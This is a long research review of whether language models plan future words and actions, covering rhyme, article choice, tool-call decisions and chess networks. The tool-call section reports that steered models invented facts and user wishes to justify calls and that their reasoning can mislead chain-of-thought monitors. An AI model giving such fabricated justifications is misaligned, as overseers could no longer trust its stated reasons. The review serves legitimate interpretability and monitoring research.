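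Replacing activations one layer at a time showed when the information moves from the last word to the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, patches at the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Patches at the line break became effective at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines switched. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information across. Ma and Rui changed only the last word's activation, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted just those outputs into an ordinary run. This switched 57% of lines, close to the effect of replacing the whole activation. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

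This is good evidence that Gemma-3-27B prepares for the rhyme at the line break, but not that it has already picked a word. The three attention heads that most strongly link the two positions put at least 95% of their attention on the last word of the first line, and the test counted any word with the right sound as a success. The same results could come from a model that copies "rhyme with dread" to the line break and chooses "bed" much later. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words.

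### Late rhyming in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for such words in five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model complete them. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when matching vowels also counted.

The researchers then drew attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one, the first line was "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features that represent being near the end of a line of verse became active. These features caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and bring the "-ayed" sound forward, which then promoted "laid". The sound was therefore available from the start,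 but the model seems to have retrieved it only near the end of the line.

To test the sound features, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them at the end of the first line and strengthened those of a different couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. The wording of the line changed too, which might suggest backward planning but could also be a side effect of disturbing the model.

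They therefore checked whether the new wording suited the new rhyme any better. They removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then steered the model towards the new rhyme in each. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both, so the steered wording gave no measurable advantage. Results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models leaned slightly in the direction expected from backward planning.

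In some of Qwen-3 14B's couplets, however, a feature for a specific word was active shortly before the word appeared, such as one for "night" before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated these kinds of features in simple children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word. This looks like planning a few words ahead, though such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

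These results seem to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3 models. The difference probably lies in the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so only the wording of the second line could point to a rhyme. Their test can therefore detect even a slight tendency in the wording. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering, which gave the model the rhyme directly and left the wording less to contribute. Their test measures whether the wording helps a model that already has the rhyme. If Qwen3 adjusts only the last few words of a line, it could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

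### A replication and its correction

The smallest models have produced the clearest negative results, after a replication that first appeared to succeed. In April 2026, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported the Claude finding in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for a model committing early to an answer that no later layer corrects. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given a single line, but it rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet. Jacopin therefore used four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage".

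Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around", repeating this at every token in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457 at one position and did not change at the others. On a graph, this gives a single spike, much like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Jacopin also looked for the attention heads that carry the decision to the output by measuring how the attention of all 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B changed during the intervention. Head 5 in layer 21 changed most, attending less to the position where the intervention took place, while a head in layer 20 attended more to it. In Llama 3.2 1B, a different head changed most for each prompt. This evidence is weaker than the patching results for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B because it shows that certain heads respond to the intervention, but not that the rhyme depends on them.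 The Gemma 2 2B measurements also come from a single prompt per transcoder.

In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction saying that the spike was at the final token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. In Claude, it was at the line break, several words earlier. At the final token, the model is about to output the rhyme, so a feature that promotes "around" can act directly on the next word. An improvising model would therefore show the same spike. The correction also makes the role of the heads less clear, since a decision made at the final token doesn't need to be carried far to affect the rhyme.

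*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed this up in September with seven combinations of small models and public transcoders. It tested 444 pairings of a poem with an alternative rhyme. The intervention had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and the effect was always strongest at the final token. Randomly chosen features also had their greatest influence on the next word there, although their effects were far smaller. The location of the peak is therefore better evidence of where interventions have the most influence than of where the model chooses a rhyme.

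A model has nothing to plan when a poem stops just before the rhyme, so Jacopin also had the models write the whole last line and steered them at the line break before it. The word added by steering became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same, so the intervention was strong enough to affect the next token but had no influence beyond it.

These negative results could reflect a poor choice of features. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a word the model had written. Jacopin had no software for drawing such tracing graphs with these transcoders and instead picked features that directly promote rhyming words. This search would miss a plan stored in another kind of feature. Jacopin checked for such plans in two ways. The first was to examine every active feature at the line break, where features pointing to the coming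 rhyme were no more common than in the middle of a line.

The second test did not use transcoders. Jacopin replaced the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, with one from a nearly identical poem that required a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Missing features can't explain this result, and it agrees with what Ma and Rui found in small models. Jacopin concludes that the Claude result may not extend to models of this size, but does not claim to have refuted it.

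### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. Ma and Rui tested 14 models with one procedure and found an effect at the line break in only one, Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues found the same effect in that model with a different method. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 2 9B shows the effect and Llama-3 70B does not. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, can't be the whole explanation either, because both Gemma models show the effect with or without it.

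The way models split text into tokens does not by itself explain why Gemma-3-27B shows the effect. Qwen and Llama combine a comma and the line break after it into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate, but Gemma-3-12B also keeps them separate and shows no effect. Ma and Rui leave open what sets the 27-billion-parameter version apart.

The April replication looked like a success because its prompt left out only the poem's last word, so it couldn't show whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it. Method matters too, because the experiments changed different things. Lindsey and colleagues moved features for particular words from token to token, but as Maar and colleagues point out, they did not analyze activations on the last word of the first line. Claude 3.5 Haiku might also switch rhymes if someone altered the sound represented there, as nearly all the open models do. The Claude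 result shows where features for planned words have an effect, but the rhyme sound could have an effect somewhere else.

The tests on open models provide little evidence either way about whether a model considers rhymes it doesn't end up using, like "habit". They mostly check whether a line ends in the right sound, and a switch from "-ing" to "-ight" doesn't show whether the model had considered both "light" and "night". Repeating the Claude experiment on a model like Gemma-3-27B would be more informative, but that would require a transcoder for a model of that size, and Hanna and Ameisen note that few are publicly available.

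## When does a readable future word count as a plan?

Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, even in models that hardly used that information there. Whether those models were planning depends on the definition. Under a weak definition, a model plans if its activations contain information about text it has not written yet. Stronger definitions also require that information to influence the text.

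### Decoding text that the model has yet to write

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how far ahead they could read from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model. They took the activation at the last word of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" and inserted it into an unrelated prompt. If the model continued with "New York City", the activation must have carried information about more than the next word. With a prompt trained for this purpose, they recovered the second token ahead about 48% of the time. They supplied the first token, "New", and tested only whether the model produced "York", so some successes need no foresight. A baseline based only on which tokens commonly follow each other scored 20.1%. The experiments went no further than four tokens ahead, and Pal and colleagues did not call the result planning.

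Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did make that claim, and for whole responses. They recorded activations after the model had read a prompt and trained small probes to predict six attributes of the response. These were its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal introduced in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement correctly. In symbols, a probe h maps the prompt's activations H to an attribute g of the response y:

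$$h_\theta(H_x) \to g(y)$$

If the probe does clearly better than chance, Dong and colleagues conclude that the model plans its response. Their probes did so for all six attributes, and also worked on a second dataset for the same task, though less accurately.

Some of these attributes are unlikely to be planned. A model presumably doesn't intend to get a medical question wrong, and a probe that predicts errors may only have learned which questions are hard. The animal is more likely to be planned because the prompt leaves the choice open. Probes predicted it well at the start of the response, less well in the middle and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret the dip as more local, word-by-word writing. But they had trained these probes on activations from the prompt, so the model might instead have kept the information in a form the probes couldn't read.

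Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, state the weak definition in general terms. They say a model plans at some scale if information about content at that scale can be decoded before the model generates it. They took activations from Llama-3.2-3B at the break before a new paragraph and tried to recover the paragraph in two ways. First, they copied the activations into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. Second, they trained a linear map from the activations to the vectors used by a text autoencoder, a system that compresses a passage into a vector and turns it back into text.

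They scored each attempt by its similarity in meaning to the real paragraph. An empty prompt scored 0.20, and a paragraph the model wrote afresh with all the earlier text available scored 0.82. The copied activations scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, so the break held roughly as much information as a five-token preview. The linear map found at least a related subject for 76% of paragraphs but recovered shared details with supporting facts for only 3%.

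Pochinkov and colleagues compared text decoded from Gemma-2-9B's activations with the topic of the next paragraph. Similarity averaged 0.12 before the paragraph break and 0.48 at the break. The model's instructions already listed the topics, so it may have looked up the next one at the break, much as Qwen-3 seems to retrieve a rhyme late in the line.

### Information that a model does not use

Hanna and Ameisen object that this definition covers too much. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of the coming numbers from its activations, but the model only has to add two each time.

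The objection also applies beyond number sequences. Dong and colleagues always had the model choose its most likely token, so the prompt determined the response. A powerful enough decoder could in principle recover every word of the response from the prompt alone. When a simple probe succeeds, it shows that the model's activations hold this information in an easily readable form, which could be a by-product of other computation.

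*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a future word could become readable in a model's activations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because later tokens will need it. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. A transformer learned pre-caching on a synthetic task, but in natural language breadcrumbs explained the results better, especially in smaller models. Pre-caching became more important with scale.

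Probes can also find information that a model didn't need for the task it learned. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses and 50% by chance. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy for this type of network was about 61%. These networks were much simpler than today's models, but large language models also start any one task with a great deal of general training.

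In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, to test directly whether the model used it. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until new classifiers did little better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

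| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect where phrases begin, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. BERT's accuracy before the removal was high, at 94%, because it could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, removing the information lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They removed it from the final layer, so earlier layers may already have used it. Even so, the probe's accuracy did not indicate how much the final prediction depended on a property.

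### Two causal definitions

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning, and both require causal evidence. For an input of n tokens, a representation of some word or concept t must cause the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1 (forward planning). The representation must also cause the model to write a context that t fits (backward planning).

Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so representing "Austin" early does not affect its choice of "is".

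The story animals seem to fail even the forward condition. In Hanna and Ameisen's patching test, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the animal from the other prompt, and most kept their original animal.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a similar definition that software can partly check. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but break down an activation itself instead of imitating an MLP. Suppose the model is about to write token y_n and will later write y_m. A feature is a *future-token encoding* if y_m is among the tokens it promotes most strongly, according to the logit lens. It has *precursor influence* if subtracting a multiple of the feature's direction from the residual stream does three things:

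1. It changes the next token, y_n.
2. It changes at least one token between y_n and y_m.
3. It removes y_m from the output.

A feature must pass both tests to count as planning. Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature affects y_m only just before the model writes y_m.

Precursor influence is easier to satisfy than backward planning because the words in between only have to change, not become a worse fit for the planned word. In one programming task, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket where it would have written a comma, and "1" never appeared. This could mean that the model originally wrote the comma to make room for "1". But closing the bracket early would prevent "1" from appearing regardless of why the model closed it, so the three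 effects are not independent pieces of evidence.

The test is stricter in another respect, since it misses any plan that does not affect the next token. Read literally, it also excludes "an accountant", because no token lies between the article and the noun, though Nainani and colleagues intend their criteria to work at any distance.

The researchers applied the criteria to 60 programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. They set aside cases where steering produced nonsense or the future token already appeared in the prompt. One of the planning cases is doubtful. The task was to compute tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, and the researchers traced the model's plan to write a "2" in the formula back to the word "find". That word seems to come from the opening of the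 instructions, "Write a function to find". A transformer's activations can't depend on later words, so the activations at that point could not yet reflect which formula was needed.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The clearest evidence for both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions comes from their simplest task. They had Claude 4 Sonnet generate descriptions of 108 professions and 350 objects, then filtered the descriptions by hand and rewrote some. Of the 458 nouns, 105 called for "an". A typical prompt gave one completed example and then "Someone who handles financial records is". The model had to choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant".

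Every Qwen-3 model tested chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an". Performance on "an" improved at 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 80% at 14 billion. The small models usually produced the right noun when the researchers supplied the correct article, so not knowing the nouns doesn't fully explain their failure.

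In the 14-billion-parameter model, an attribution graph showed features for "accountant" active at the word "is". These fed into features for saying "an", making that word more likely. To test this across the dataset, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly.

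They first set the planning features to zero on the prompts each model had answered correctly. This lowered the probability of the correct article, but only where the answer was "an". They then multiplied the features by five on the prompts the model had got wrong. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while prompts requiring "a" hardly changed. Multiplying random features by five did not help. The asymmetry probably arises because "a" is the default, so the model needs information about the noun mainly to override it.

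A less interesting possible explanation is that the direction of the "accountant" feature happens to resemble the direction for "an", so that strengthening one automatically raises the other. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again while holding all other features at their original values. This leaves the direct effect on the output but blocks effects that pass through features such as "say an". Setting the planning features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features.

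The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing the article would involve no planning. A second task makes this less likely, because it tested phrases like "is 1 dog", which are hard to see as single stored units. The prompt described some animals, said how many had left, and stopped at "Now, there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when one animal remained, and changing the features for the number affected this choice. Smaller models could do the subtraction but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

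The results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, the models had few planning features for nouns that would determine the choice between "el" and "la", and changing those features had little effect. Chinese places a measure word between a number and a noun, and the noun determines which measure word is used. In a set of only ten sentences, swapping planning features between sentences produced the other sentence's measure word up to 52% of the time.

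All these tasks involve preparing just one or two words ahead. They also show that a model can look ahead in one of the two senses without doing so in the other. The model needs "accountant" to choose "an", so representing the noun helps with the next token. This satisfies Hanna and Ameisen's definition, but it need not be pre-caching, which is work done for later tokens.

### What can a defender of the weaker definition reply?

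A probe's predictions can be useful even if we can't explain what it detects. Dong and colleagues suggest using probes to detect likely errors early and have the model look up facts before it continues. This would work whether the probe has found a plan or only a sign that the question is hard, provided its predictions remain reliable on new questions.

Decoding can also show more than the contents of the prompt. The story animal became easiest to read in the later layers, which suggests that the model's own processing made it accessible. Pochinkov and colleagues copied activations into an empty prompt, and the model turned them into text on the right subject without a trained probe that could have done the reasoning. The model can therefore use the information, but it may not have needed it in the original run, where it could still attend to everything it had read.

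A defender can also question the negative result for story animals. Hanna and Ameisen replaced activations only at the last token of the prompt, so the model could still draw on the rest of the original story. They acknowledge that several features might determine the animal, in which case an experiment would have to change all of them to have a strong effect. Llama-3 8B, the only one of their models that Dong and colleagues also studied, responded more than the others.

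Requiring backward planning may be too strict. One model continued a story with "a small, curious fox", and Hanna and Ameisen point out that many animals can be small and curious, so the words before "fox" did little to prepare for it. But a human author could decide on a fox before starting the sentence and write the same words. The pharmacy model could likewise decide early to offer to contact the doctor without changing anything it writes before the offer.

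Both causal definitions have a more basic limitation for unchosen options, because they start from a word that the model goes on to write. Nainani and colleagues describe one case of "competing plans", in which a version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning had features for both "2" and a minus sign while working on tetrahedral numbers. It wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), but produced the correct one when they suppressed the minus sign. But both symbols appear in the wrong formula, so neither was an unchosen option.

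## Is an action settled before the model reasons in text?

An action such as editing a customer's record has effects outside the text, whereas a planned word only has to fit its sentence. If the model has already settled on the action and its reasoning only justifies that choice, a monitor that reads the chain of thought is less likely to catch a bad decision early.

Esakkiraja and colleagues used their tool-call probes to look for such early decisions in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

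### Reading the choice before the reasoning starts

The models received requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. When2Call pairs each request with a list of tools, which may be empty. A tool call is the right response in about 57% of its cases. In the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. BFCL supplied simple requests that a tool can handle and requests that none of the available tools fit. The probes had to predict what the model would do, whether or not that was the right response.

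Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Accuracy dropped noticeably about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered and was almost perfect by the end. Predictions from before the reasoning matched those from its end more than 80% of the time.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. However, their probes read one token at a time, and a token early in the reasoning may mostly hold what the model needs to continue its sentence. The leaning could still be stored at the end of the prompt, where later tokens can attend to it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this alternative explanation. Linear probes that read single tokens in a model's reasoning predicted its final answer at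 close to chance, while probes that combined information from all the tokens so far succeeded.

### Pushing the model towards the other choice

To test whether the signal affects behavior, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models towards or away from a tool call. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the model's choice, with each value based on 100 examples.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
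|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated control direction never changed a choice, so a general disturbance of the model is unlikely to explain these results. But the effect was uneven. For GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, tripling the steering strength raised suppression only from 10% to 11%, even though a probe could decode the model's choice well.

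In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only tool available was one for setting the volume. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, the model explained that it had no way to play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song played, that it had the volume tool, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100". It then made that tool call.

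The flips show that this direction can influence the choice, but they don't show when the model makes it. The steering vector came from activations recorded before the reasoning, but the researchers added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so they were still steering the model as it reasoned.

Qwen3-4B was harder to steer when it answered without reasoning first. On When2Call, the strongest steering induced a tool call in 29% of cases without reasoning and 62% with it. If the choice were already fixed by the end of the prompt, it should have been about equally easy to change in both modes. The reasoning may have amplified the steering, or the steering vector may have had more effect because it acted on more tokens. In either case, part of the effect seems to have arisen during the reasoning.

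### Justifying the new choice

Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered responses with the originals and sorted the differences into six categories. The two judges agreed on the category for 161 of the tool calls that steering induced. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call. In another 48, it mentioned an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, but dismissed it on weak grounds.

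By contrast, when steering suppressed a call, the model invented support in only 4 of the 88 cases on which the judges agreed. In 61, it hedged at length or wavered between the options, and in the other 23 it argued fluently for its new choice. For example, when a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B would normally have searched immediately. Under steering, it questioned whether the city's name needed a state after it, wrote almost three times as much reasoning, and asked the user for more details.

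The judges knew which response was steered and saw both final actions, so their assessments were not blind. The choice of examples also partly explains the high rate of invented support. Researchers could induce a tool call only where the model had not made one, often because no tool fitted or some information was missing, and almost any argument for a call in such a case would be bad. Still, the "baby Shark" reasoning contains no sign of the intervention, and a monitor that relied on it would be wrong about why the model changed the volume.

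### A decision or a property of the prompt?

A more basic problem with the probe results is that Esakkiraja and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the prompt text. The probe might rely on words about the weather, or it might detect only whether a suitable tool is available, which would be enough to predict many of the choices.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed for whether a model needed a tool, rather than whether it would call one. They labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without it. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted this with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models, about the same range as for the tool-call decision. Yet the models often called tools they didn't need. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which a model could solve directly.

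Sun and colleagues conclude that the models internally represent when they need a tool but fail to act on this information. The probe could instead be detecting signs of difficulty in the prompt, such as very large numbers in a multiplication. To test this, they trained a second probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, then used each probe's output to tell a model whether to call a tool. With a similar number of calls, 84.8% of answers were correct with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. They accept that this does not show that their probe is independent of surface cues.

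*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation or stay silent, includes the missing text-only baseline. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used only the text, a difference within the margin of error. The probe's predictions stayed close to the text baseline for most of the reasoning and improved sharply at the end, so this model seems to have reached its decision while reasoning. With reasoning turned off, a probe at the same position scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. Activations can therefore encode an early decision that the prompt's wording predicts poorly, but a model that is about to reason may not have made one yet.

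Another way to deal with the confound is to keep the prompt almost constant. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built pairs of programming requests that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only pairs that showed this contrast and turned the model's reasoning off. Adding the average difference between the "write" and "discuss" activations at the last token of the prompt produced a call in every held-out "discuss" case, and subtracting it prevented every call in the "write" cases.

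The same vector worked less reliably in long customer-service conversations with many tools. It prevented 37% of the calls the model would have made and induced calls in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size changed the outcome in at most 1.5% of cases.

Gong and colleagues also found that the model came close to calling a tool by default. With a neutral request, the prompt's instructions and formatting template gave a tool call an average probability of 0.85. Verbs like "discuss" lowered it to 0.004, largely through features that made a call less likely. When the researchers switched off five of these features without changing the request, the model called a tool in 25.5% of the "discuss" cases.

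Here the action the model didn't take had support inside the model, and identifiable features worked against it. But those features may respond only to a type of request, not to what a tool call would achieve. The results also don't show that the model decided early, because with reasoning turned off, the last token of the prompt comes immediately before the model either opens a tool call or starts its reply. This is much like the position just before the rhyme in Jacopin's corrected replication.

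### Early answers and performative reasoning

For multiple-choice questions, a probe is less likely to succeed just by reading the prompt, since a small classifier can't answer unfamiliar history questions. Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answer of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from part of their reasoning. They used a probe, interrupted the model and made it answer, and had another language model read the text and report any answer it indicated. They call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were not.

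On MMLU-Redux, which consists largely of recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader of the text could tell the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe began with at least 90% confidence in one answer and never fell below that. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning to find its answer.

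The responses with high confidence throughout also contained fewer moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realization, at 0.020 per step compared with 0.045 in the others. The first rate is a little under half the second, so Boppana and colleagues overstate the difference when they say that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

Performative reasoning appears more or less common depending on how it is measured. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trains models to write less of it, reports the highest initial score of four domains for tool use, at 0.527. It reports only 0.016 for MMLU-Redux, where Boppana and colleagues found the clearest case of performative reasoning.

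A probe trained to predict a model's final answer can also pick up the word the model is about to write instead. Reasoning often names several candidates, and the activation just before each name has to help produce it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes to predict the next candidate and the final answer. They tested both probes on logic puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate and before it had mentioned the right one. The probes identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing.

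This problem doesn't account for every case in which a probe can read the answer early. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that used all the preceding tokens. The probe read the final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention, and could do so before the model had mentioned any option. For tool calls, the problem mainly affects the almost perfect readings at the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to write the call. Readings taken before the reasoning starts are less affected.

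### When the early reading and the final action differ

In up to a fifth of the cases studied by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the probe's reading before the reasoning differed from its reading at the end. In some of these cases, the model may have dropped an option. For example, it might have leaned towards a call, then found while reasoning that the user had left out a required detail and asked for it instead. But the early probe also makes mistakes, and some prompts may not have produced any early leaning. The study did not establish which of these happened, and even if the model did switch, that would not show that it had evaluated the call before dropping it.

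Researchers can check whether a model already leans toward an action by interrupting its reasoning and making it act. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* with gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key and open a door in a small maze, choosing one of four moves at a time. They cut off its reasoning at many points across 1,276 decisions and recorded the probability it gave each move. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The favored move then changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

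The model therefore chose its move during its reasoning, often well before the text showed the choice. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a written commitment, the favored move had usually stopped changing hundreds of tokens earlier.

The model favored each abandoned move for a time, at least when the researchers forced it to choose. Why it switched is less clear. Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about the state of the maze at many of these points. Of 682 changes in the favored move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether one of its answers was correct. Activation patterns were similar whether the model switched to a better move or a worse one. So the model rarely switched because it noticed a factual mistake, though it could have compared routes in ways these questions didn't cover.

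The reasoning text strongly influenced the move in this task, so it was not just a justification added afterwards. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of at least 0.60 to the move that matched that reasoning and at most 0.17 to its original move. Steering the last 12 reasoning tokens towards a particular move succeeded only 3.6% of the time, no better than steering in a random direction, though other layers or directions might have worked better.

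## What do game-playing networks show about moves considered and dropped?

When Okcu and colleagues interrupted a language model in a maze, they could see which moves it favored along the way, but not why it dropped them. Networks that play board games and puzzles are easier to study because each turn has a short list of legal moves, the rules determine what every move leads to, and researchers can work out whether a given plan would succeed. They can check a plan decoded from the activations against the board, even if the network later abandoned it.

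### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural-network chess engine, normally combines a network with a search program that tries out possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. Like a language model, the network is a transformer, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board.

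Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles with only one winning move. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it chooses the knight's. They kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve these.

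The researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the landing square of the first move should obviously matter too. Among the other 61 squares, even the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

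One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero did far more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random weights.

So a future move can affect Leela's present choice, but these tests covered only lines of play that Leela chose. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines. They also left out the puzzles Leela failed, because they would not have known which other line to look for.

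### Two candidate moves at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for alternative lines in positions where Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. The two lines also had to use different squares. Only around 600 puzzles in a database of about four million met these and other conditions.

Patching the landing square of one line's first move consistently made the other line more likely, and patching the landing square of the same line's third move often did too. Leela therefore represents something about where a move leads even when it may not play that move.

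This doesn't show that Leela compares the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must sum to 1, so anything that weakens one line raises the probabilities of the others. The results would also fit a network that scores each line separately and outputs whichever scores higher. Consistent with this, the attention head that Jenner and colleagues found seemed to carry information back along each line independently. The samples were small (36 to 111 puzzles per group), and Cruz did not test whether Leela found anything wrong with the line it didn't play.

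### Winning moves that disappear in the last layers

The chess network Leela sometimes finds a winning move in its middle layers and then plays a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, discovered this by adapting the logit lens to show which move each layer favors. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". In almost half of them, the right moves lead to checkmate.

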